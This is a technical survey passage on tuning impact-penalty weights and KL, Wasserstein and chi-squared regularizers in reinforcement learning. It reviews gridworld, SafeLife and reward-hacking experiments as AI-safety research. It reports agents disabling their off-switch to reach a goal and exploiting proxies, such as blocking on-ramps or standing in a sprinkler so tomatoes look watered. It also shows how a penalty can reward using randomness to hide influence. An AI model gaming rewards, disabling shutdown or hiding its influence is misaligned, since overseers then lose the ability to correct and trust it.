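The agent does nothing when λ is above 0.2 and chooses the drastic policy when λ is below it. The modest policy never has the highest score, because it beats doing nothing only if λ is below 0.15 and beats the drastic policy only if λ is above 0.23. At the switch, the budget from the previous argument is 1/0.2 = 5, which equals the drastic policy's impact. So a designer who knew which impacts were dangerous could have recognized the danger from the budget.

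### Sweeps in small gridworlds

The main experiments on the choice of weight date from 2018 to 2020 and used simple games. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues varied λ, the discount and the number of auxiliary rewards for a learning agent in five tiny gridworlds. For example, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, or without bumping into a person. After 6,000 training episodes, the researchers recorded whether the agent completed the task and whether it caused the side effect. The default settings were λ = 0.67, a discount of 0.996 and 30 random auxiliary rewards with values between 0 and 1.

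In the crate task, small values of λ led to side effects. In all the gridworlds with a goal, the agent never reached it when λ was above 1. This threshold follows from the normalization. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can collect no auxiliary reward. The normalized penalty is therefore exactly 1, and the goal is worth 1 − λ. By the bounded-reward argument, the agent accepts a total normalized impact of at most 1.49 at λ = 0.67, and ending the episode uses 1 of that.

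The threshold was the same across gridworlds only because every goal was worth 1. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, goals were worth 50, so the threshold would have been λ = 50.

An agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model had the best outcome in all five gridworlds at λ = 0.67. No single weight could do this for the learning agent, which compared only one step of action with one step of inaction. In the gridworld that tested whether the agent would disable its off-switch to reach the goal, the learning agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. In the other four, it needed λ below 1 to reach the goal.

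According to the paper, a single step of inaction looks almost harmless to the agent because it could still disable the switch on the next step. With one auxiliary reward of 1 per step for staying on, disabling the switch raises the attainable value only from 249 to 250, a normalized penalty of 0.4%. But the agent is choosing between shutdown and staying on indefinitely, and comparing those directly would give an unnormalized penalty of 250 instead of 1.

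Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty in each environment and kept the best one, so they didn't test whether a weight tuned in one environment works in another. This tuning compares the penalties fairly at their best, but it used each environment's true performance score, which a designer worried about unknown side effects doesn't have.

### Sweeps in SafeLife

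*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, die or persist. The agent earns three points for each cell it creates in a target area and one point for each red cell it removes. Fragile green patterns nearby don't affect its reward, but the benchmark measures how much the agent disturbs them. Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a basic penalty of λ points for each cell that differed from its starting state. Each agent then played 100 levels ten times each.

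The table gives the share of the task completed, followed by the damage to green patterns as a share of the maximum. "Spawners" are cells that keep producing new life at random.

| Task | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, static level | 48%, 35% | 48%, 33% | 42%, 21% | 26%, 13% |
| Remove patterns, static level | 76%, 27% | 70%, 21% | 70%, 19% | 49%, 12% |
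| Create patterns, spawners | 48%, 27% | 39%, 22% | 29%, 23% | 3%, 7% |
| Remove patterns, spawners | 76%, 28% | 70%, 23% | 29%, 10% | 1%, 1% |

A weight of 1 was a reasonable compromise on both static tasks, even though a created cell was worth three times as much as a removed one. The same weight did not work on levels with spawners, where new cells appeared whatever the agent did and the agent was penalized for them. On the removal task with spawners, even λ = 0.5 led the agent to destroy the spawners' patterns, raising damage to them from 9% to 91% of the maximum.

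In a third kind of task, the agent only had to find the exit, worth one point, among patterns that changed by themselves. It succeeded 64% of the time without a penalty but only 6.7% of the time at λ = 0.1, with no reduction in damage to the green patterns. At that weight, the penalty for ten changed cells cancelled the whole reward. The results seem to come from a single trained agent per setting, so small differences between neighbouring weights mean little, but these drops are too large to be noise.

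Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife and came closest to a real test of transfer by tuning the settings on one task and reusing them on three others. They replaced the many random auxiliary rewards with one, the output of a small network trained to compress what the agent saw. They also dropped the normalization, so their λ is in points per unit of auxiliary reward and isn't comparable with the earlier 0.67. Their λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1 during training.

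| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy static level (used for tuning) | 28% | higher |
| Remove patterns, easy static level | about 75% | about the same |
| Create patterns, harder static level | 63% | lower |
| Create patterns, spawners | 39% | 111% |

With a λ of 0.1, the agent still did its job and caused less damage on every task. But the reduction in side effects ranged from a quarter to nearly three quarters, which is too inconsistent to base a conversion on. Each task also had its own learned auxiliary reward, so λ multiplied a slightly different quantity each time. Nobody tried other weights on the three new tasks, so 0.1 may have been far from the best choice there.

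Even on the tuning task, the same settings gave different results in a second experiment, which tried final weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 on newly generated levels. At 0.1, the agent earned 98% of the unpenalized agent's reward with just over half of its side effects, compared with 28% in the first experiment. At 0.5 it became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

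Recent work still tunes fixed weights separately for each method. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to change one chosen feature of their environment without changing the others. It gives each other feature a penalty weight of λ/k, where the feature runs from 0 to k, so each penalty is between 0 and λ. Dividing by k removes the units of the features but not those of the reward. λ was 10 for two of the paper's learning algorithms and 2 for the third.

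*RLVP* (2026) tests the limiting case of a penalty with no task reward, although it penalizes breaking rules along the way rather than impact. Task success fell to zero on every training run because the agent learned to avoid penalties without doing anything useful. This resembles the behavior of the inactive agents in SafeLife.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, criticize AUP for offering no principled way to choose λ, and they adjust it during use instead. Their penalty has the same form as AUP's but replaces attainable values with scores from several overseers, such as smaller language models. They update λ with the rule from *Conformal Decision Theory*, which steers the average loss toward a target, but they reverse its direction because a higher λ means more caution here. They drop AUP's normalization because λ adapts to the scale of the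 scores.

They report that violation rates closely matched their targets on software-engineering tasks and in text-based games that record unethical actions. A designer can therefore carry the target rate from one task to another and let λ settle at a different value in each. The units of the overseers' scores still affect how fast λ settles. Multiplying the scores by 10 makes the right λ a tenth as large and gives each adjustment of the same size ten times the effect.

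The guarantee relies on the agent falling back on its safe default action when λ is large enough. But an action that every overseer scores exactly like the default has zero penalty, so no value of λ will stop the agent from taking it.

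## Whether an impact penalty can be rewritten as a divergence

A designer can rewrite an impact penalty exactly as a KL penalty if the objective already has a KL term. Subtracting λ times impact is then equivalent to measuring KL divergence from a different base distribution, one that gives high-impact actions less probability. Without a KL term this doesn't work, because an impact penalty depends on what actions do, while KL divergence depends only on how often a policy takes them. Some impact measures are themselves distances between probability distributions, but over outcomes instead of actions.

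### Moving the penalty into the base distribution

Let I(a) be the impact of action a. With both penalties present, the objective is

E_π[r] − λ · E_π[I] − β · KL(π ‖ D).

Define a reweighted base distribution

D′(a) = D(a) · exp(−λI(a)/β) / W, where W = E_D[exp(−λI/β)].

Taking logarithms gives ln D = ln D′ + λI/β + ln W. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence,

KL(π ‖ D) = KL(π ‖ D′) − (λ/β) · E_π[I] − ln W.

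When we multiply by β and put this back into the objective, the two impact terms cancel:

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ D′) + β ln W.

The last term is the same for every policy, so the impact penalty has disappeared into the base distribution.

Suppose D takes three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 2 and 3, and their impacts are 0, 0.5 and 4. With λ = β = 1, tilting D by reward minus impact gives weights of 0.5, 1.793 and 0.037, which normalize to 0.215, 0.770 and 0.016. Reweighting D by exp(−I) instead gives a new base of 0.672, 0.326 and 0.002, and tilting that base by reward alone gives the same policy.

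| λ | β | Reweighted base | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500, 0.400, 0.100 | 0.092, 0.541, 0.368 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.672, 0.326, 0.002 | 0.215, 0.770, 0.016 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.672, 0.326, 0.002 | 0.428, 0.565, 0.007 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.606, 0.378, 0.016 | 0.355, 0.602, 0.043 |

The rewritten objective still has two settings. The ratio λ/β determines the shape of the new base, and β determines how strongly the objective pulls the policy toward it. Doubling both λ and β leaves the base unchanged and strengthens the pull. Doubling β alone raises the frequency of the high-impact third action from 1.6% to 4.3%, because D itself takes that action 10% of the time. A designer who tightens the KL penalty for safety therefore has to raise λ in proportion to keep the same protection against impact.

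The new base also works with quantilizers and best-of-n. When impacts are never negative, a program can sample from it with the accept-or-redraw method used for the Boltzmann tilt, accepting each draw with probability exp(−λI/β). In the running example, suppose the harmful actions have an impact of 4, all others have an impact of 0, and λ/β = 1. Reweighting cuts the base probability of harm from one in a million to about 0.018 in a million, so the worst-case probability of harm for a 0.01-quantilizer falls from 100 in a million to 1.8 in a million. But if the measure assigns an impact of 1 to ordinary actions and 0 to harmful ones, reweighting makes harm 2.7 times as likely even before any optimization.

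### How much the rewriting proves

The proof doesn't depend on I measuring impact. A penalty on the number of vowels in a reply could be absorbed into the base in the same way. The reward could be absorbed too, making the new base the Boltzmann-tilted policy and the whole objective minus β times the KL divergence from it. The identity shows only that a KL term can absorb any quantity with a fixed value for each action, not that impact is a kind of divergence.

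When the agent acts over several steps and the designer reweights the base separately in each state s, the term β ln W(s) has to stay in the reward, because the normalizing constant W(s) depends on the state and the agent's actions influence which states it reaches. For example, if every available action has an impact of 4 in one room and 0 in another, reweighting changes nothing in either room, because it multiplies all the probabilities there by the same factor. With λ = β = 1, the agent's only reason to stay out of the first room is the β ln W(s) term, which is −4 per step there and 0 in the second room. A language model answering a fixed prompt doesn't have this problem, since it can't influence the prompt.

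### Impact penalties without a KL term

Without the KL term, the objective is the average of r − λI, which is linear in the policy, so putting all the probability on one best action is always optimal. In the three-action example, the agent always takes the third action if λ is below 0.29, the second if λ is between 0.29 and 4, and the first if λ is above 4. In contrast, a KL-penalized policy gives some probability to every action in its base at any positive β.

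The identity reaches the deterministic policy as a limit, but the reweighted base then no longer describes any behaviour that the agent stays near. With λ = 1 and β = 0.01, the reweighted base takes the second action with a probability of about e^(−50), while the best policy takes it almost always. The divergence between them is about 50 nats, which at 0.01 per nat gives a penalty of 0.5, the same as the original impact penalty.

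A more direct attempt would use inaction as the base, since many impact measures compare what happens with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But any policy that ever acts has an infinite KL divergence from a policy that always does nothing. We could soften the base so that it does nothing 99.9% of the time and divides the remaining 0.1% equally among a thousand actions. A policy that always takes the same one of those actions then has a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, which is the same for opening a window as for burning down the house.

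### The same divergence for different consequences

Suppose the base policy presses a certain button half the time. A policy that always presses it has a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the base, whether the button does nothing, turns on a lamp or releases a poison. Now suppose a model writes a text with 100 places where either of two synonyms would do, and the base policy chooses each with equal probability. A policy that always chooses the first synonym has a divergence of 100 × 0.69, or 69 nats, although no reader would notice a difference. A KL budget of 4.61 nats therefore rules out always choosing the first synonym but permits always pressing the button, even if it releases a poison.

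*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism about single words. In its example, a model is given a picture of a small cat. The reference policy usually outputs "cat", one new policy usually outputs "kitten", and another usually outputs "table". The KL divergence is infinite for both new policies because the policies don't share the same possible words. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure, from the reference is the same for both.

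Their alternative is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest possible total of probability moved times distance moved when turning one distribution into the other. The designer chooses the distance between each pair of outcomes. If "cat" is 0.1 from "kitten" and 1 from "table", shifting 90% of the probability from "cat" to "kitten" gives a total of 0.09, and shifting it to "table" gives 0.9. Na and colleagues report that a penalty of this type led to better replies than KL and several related penalties in their tests.

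This handles the synonyms but not the button, because similar words can have very different effects, as when an agent adds a zero to a payment. The cost would have to reflect what happens after the model writes the word, and specifying that is the original problem of measuring impact.

### Divergence between outcomes

A middle position is to compare outcomes instead of the agent's actions. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the probabilities of future worlds with the AI on and with it off. If worlds are described in full detail, each one either contains the running AI or doesn't, so it has zero probability in one of the two cases. KL divergence would then be infinite, as it is when the base policy always does nothing. This is one reason they group worlds into coarse cells. Worlds with and without the AI can fall into the same cell, so the cell's two probabilities can be compared.

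Comparing probabilities also handles chaotic effects sensibly. In one of their examples, an AI serves an unpredictable voter apricots instead of biscuits on the morning of a very close election, and Alice wins instead of Bob. The two resulting worlds differ greatly, but nobody could have predicted the effect of the apricots, so serving them barely changes the probability that Alice wins, and the impact is small.

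Several of their measures are mathematical distances between outcome distributions. Leaving aside some background facts that it also varies, the version with utility functions takes the largest change in expected utility over a set of these functions. Measures of this form are called integral probability metrics. If the set contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the result is total variation distance. If it contains every function whose slope is at most 1, the result is a Wasserstein distance.

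The detectability version uses density ratios, as KL does. Its threshold is reached when observed data are, on average, ten times as likely with the AI on as with it off, or the reverse. If the on-to-off likelihood ratio is averaged over futures with the AI on, the average equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, so the threshold corresponds to a chi-squared divergence of 9.

Such measures don't fit the reweighting identity, however, because they assign no fixed impact to each action. In the earlier example of a variable that is equally likely to be high or low without the AI, always setting it high or always setting it low has an impact of 0.5 on the cell measure, but choosing between the two by coin toss has an impact of zero. If setting it high earns 1, setting it low earns 0.8, and λ = 1, then after the penalty, always choosing high scores 0.5 and tossing the coin scores 0.9. The penalty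 therefore rewards the AI for using randomness to hide its influence, even though it controls the variable completely in every case.

The result also depends heavily on the list of outcomes. Naiff and Goel (*Low-impact agency*, 2023) repeat Armstrong's warning about an AI that slightly unbalances the Earth and shifts the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing everyone would be trivial in comparison.

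### Testing the value-difference form

Naiff and Goel put relative reachability and attainable utility preservation into a single formula, which they describe as based on a divergence:

d(s; s′) = Σ w_i · f( V_i(s′) − V_i(s) ), summed over a set of goals i.

Here s is the current state, s′ is the comparison state, and V_i is the most the agent could achieve on goal i from a given state. For relative reachability, each goal is to reach one particular state, each weight is one over the number of states, and f keeps losses and sets gains to zero. For attainable utility preservation, the designer chooses the goals and f takes the absolute value.

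A divergence compares two probability distributions. It is never negative, is zero only when the two are identical, and doesn't have to be symmetric. The formula compares two states, but we can treat each as a distribution with all its probability on that state. The formula's value is never negative for either choice of f.

The third requirement is harder to meet. Attainable utility preservation fails it whenever a change doesn't affect how well the agent could achieve the auxiliary goals. If the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, a robot can smash vases and still have an impact of zero. Undiscounted relative reachability also fails, because it assigns zero impact to any change the agent can undo.

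With a discount, however, relative reachability passes the test for individual states. Moving between two different states takes at least one step, so the comparison state is less reachable from any other state than from itself. In the earlier example of a room with two vases, with a discount of 0.99, the impact is 0.498 if both vases are intact in the comparison state and the agent has broken one. It is 0.005 if one vase is broken in the comparison state and both are intact now.

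Random outcomes cause another failure. For measures that use a list of world features, Naiff and Goel suggest averaging the largest difference between the current features and the comparison features. Suppose there is a single feature that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently in both worlds. The two distributions are identical, yet the average difference is 0.5. An agent that fixes the feature at 1 also gets 0.5, so the measure can't distinguish complete control of the feature from no effect. If the two worlds share the same random events, an agent with no effect gets zero, but then the measure depends on how the designer pairs the worlds as well as on the two distributions.

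It is therefore better to treat the general formula as a family of penalties on states. Their advantage over divergences is that they account for the size of a loss and let the designer choose which abilities count. However, Naiff and Goel note that a penalty on the agent's own gains in ability may not stop it from building a second system with greater abilities. Outcome distributions avoid this weakness because they include whatever the second system does.

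### What a KL budget implies about outcomes

A KL budget on the policy π puts an upper bound on how far the distribution of outcomes can diverge from the one under the base policy D. This follows from the data-processing inequality. A given action leads to the same distribution of outcomes under both policies, so the density ratio of an action-outcome pair equals the density ratio of its action. The KL divergence between the two distributions over pairs is therefore KL(π ‖ D). Discarding the action can't increase the divergence, so the divergence between the outcome distributions is at most KL(π ‖ D).

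The second step is Pinsker's inequality, by which total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). The average of any outcome measure with range R can therefore change by at most R · √(KL/2), the same limit as for a bounded proxy error. If impact lies between 0 and 1 and the KL budget is Δ, then

E_π[I] ≤ E_D[I] + √(Δ/2).

To get this guarantee, the designer only needs to know that impact is bounded, not how it works. But the guarantee still allows whatever damage the base policy already does.

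Using the bound as a conversion severely limits the reward gain. Keeping the increase in impact below 0.05 requires a KL budget of 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats, which permits a gain of only 0.1σ when rewards are normally distributed.

No bound holds in the other direction, so a low measured impact does not limit the KL budget that a policy would need. The policy with consistent synonyms is 69 nats from its base but changes no outcome that matters. If a policy achieves the same results as the base through an action that the base never takes, its divergence from the base is infinite.

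### Divergence over visited states

For an agent that acts over many steps, another candidate is the occupation measure from the duality proof, which is how often the agent takes each action in each state. It covers more consequences than the policy's choices alone, because an early action affects which states come later. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for limiting the chi-squared divergence between occupation measures.

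They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of c > 0 across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere the two can differ in any way. Reward hacking then means that optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. Write g for the policy's gain in proxy reward and χ² for the chi-squared divergence between its occupation measure and the base policy's. Measuring each reward in units of its standard deviation under the base, they prove that

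true gain ≥ (1/c) · ( g − √((1 − c²) · χ²) ),

provided that the policy never visits anything that the base policy never visits. The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, which has a variance of 1 − c² under the base.

Maximizing the right-hand side is equivalent to maximizing the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − c²) and σ is the proxy's standard deviation. This is a rare case in which theory supplies the weight. The base policy scores zero on the right-hand side, so the exact optimum never has a lower true reward than the base, which protects against hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that in some environments no policy scores above zero even though better policies exist, so the theorem does not guarantee improvement.

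For a single decision in the running example, the 0.01-quantilizer gains 2.67 standard deviations on the proxy and has a chi-squared divergence of 99, so the bound is positive only if the correlation is above about 0.96. The paper also shows that the correlation is at least 0.97 if the proxy's average squared error under the base is at most 3% of the true reward's variance, which helps to check such a condition.

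Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation, and train against it. Their bound on the true gain is

c · g − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − g²).

With a correlation of 0.6, a proxy gain of 2 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, the newer bound guarantees a true gain of 1.2, while the earlier one guarantees 0.67. Rearranging the formulas shows that both bounds become positive when g² exceeds (1 − c²)χ². They therefore certify the same policies as safe, but can rank them differently. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than those of the earlier method. They also note that the worst case is unlimited wherever the base policy never goes.

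### Why a penalty on each action can fail

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing the average divergence between action probabilities can't give a comparable guarantee. For KL, chi-squared and every other divergence of the same general type, and any fixed way of scaling the penalty, they construct an environment where some policy improves the penalized objective but lowers the true reward.

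The construction relies on small changes to the policy that add up over many steps. In one state, the base policy has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a bad state, which the proxy rates highly. With a discount of 0.99, that chance is 1%, and the base policy spends half of its discounted time in the bad state. A policy with a 2% chance of moving spends two thirds of its discounted time there. At each step before the move, the KL divergence between the two policies is only 0.004 nats.

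The impossibility result depends on *averaging* the divergence over steps. In this example, the weight on the average KL divergence must be at least 254 to cancel the proxy's gain. With a discount of 0.999 and a matching chance of 0.1%, it must be at least about 2,580, so no fixed weight works for every discount. If the penalty uses the discounted total instead, the required weight is about 2.5 in the first case and 2.6 in the second.

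The total has a more general advantage. Imagine ending each episode at random, with a probability of 1 − γ after each step. The KL divergence between the two policies' histories up to that point equals the discounted total of the divergences at each step. The final state and action are part of the history, so by the data-processing inequality

KL between occupation measures ≤ discounted total KL between actions.

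A budget on total KL therefore limits how far the visited states can shift. The two sides are equal when only one sequence of actions leads to each state, as Laidlaw and colleagues prove for a language model writing text. They expect the difference between the two sides to matter more as language models use tools and hold longer conversations.

### Results in five environments

The experiments used five environments in which optimizing a proxy goes wrong. In the traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed, and unrestricted agents block the on-ramps so that cars on the highway move freely. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political damage caused by restrictions, and the proxy for controlling blood glucose emphasizes the price of insulin. In the fourth environment, a language model is trained against a small reward model, with a larger one as the true reward. In the last, a robot waters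 tomatoes in a gridworld but can stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
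| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| States and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

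The glucose results are the clearest evidence for the occupation measure. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions but can move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing actions did not improve on the base policy, while penalizing visited states and actions closed 86% of the gap to an agent trained on the true reward. The same method closed only 11% of the gap in the pandemic simulator, and in traffic it was slightly better than the action penalties.

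In theory, chi-squared penalizes very unusual behaviour much more than KL does, because it averages density ratios instead of their logarithms, but the measured differences are mostly small. For the language model, the difference between 16.94 and 16.81 is smaller than the spread between runs with KL. When the penalty covered only states, not actions, KL did better than chi-squared in the pandemic and traffic simulators, although KL's traffic results varied enormously. The researchers chose the best weights using the true reward, which a designer doesn't have.

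The penalty is also harder to measure. Action probabilities are available directly, but Laidlaw and colleagues had to estimate density ratios from the output of a second network, which they trained to distinguish the policy's states from the base policy's. Errors in that network make the penalty inaccurate.

### Whether any weight works

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) ask whether any suitable weight exists. For each of four gridworlds they trained a safe base policy, a policy that exploits the proxy, and an intended policy that uses the true reward. They then checked whether any positive λ would rank the intended policy above the other two, given each policy's proxy reward and its divergence from the base.

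Such a λ has to be small enough that the intended policy scores higher than the base and large enough that the intended policy scores higher than the exploiting one. Suppose the proxy rewards are 1 for the base, 3 for the intended policy and 10 for the exploiting policy, and the intended and exploiting policies have divergences of 2 and 4 from the base. The intended policy then scores higher than the base only if λ is below 1, and higher than the exploiting policy only if λ is above 3.5, so no λ satisfies both conditions.

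The table shows how many of the ten training runs had a suitable λ. The policies either chose actions with probabilities that rose smoothly with their value, or chose at random 5% of the time and otherwise took the best action.

| Policies | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | square root of chi-squared | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
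| Smooth | KL | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% random | square root of chi-squared | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5% random | KL | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The paper proposes a competing method, but the arithmetic behind its objection is sound. A divergence from the base penalizes unfamiliar good behaviour along with unfamiliar bad behaviour. These results don't contradict the theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues, which guarantees only that the optimum is no worse than the base. The check also covered only three policies per game, so a penalized agent might still find a fourth policy that improves on the base without matching the intended policy.
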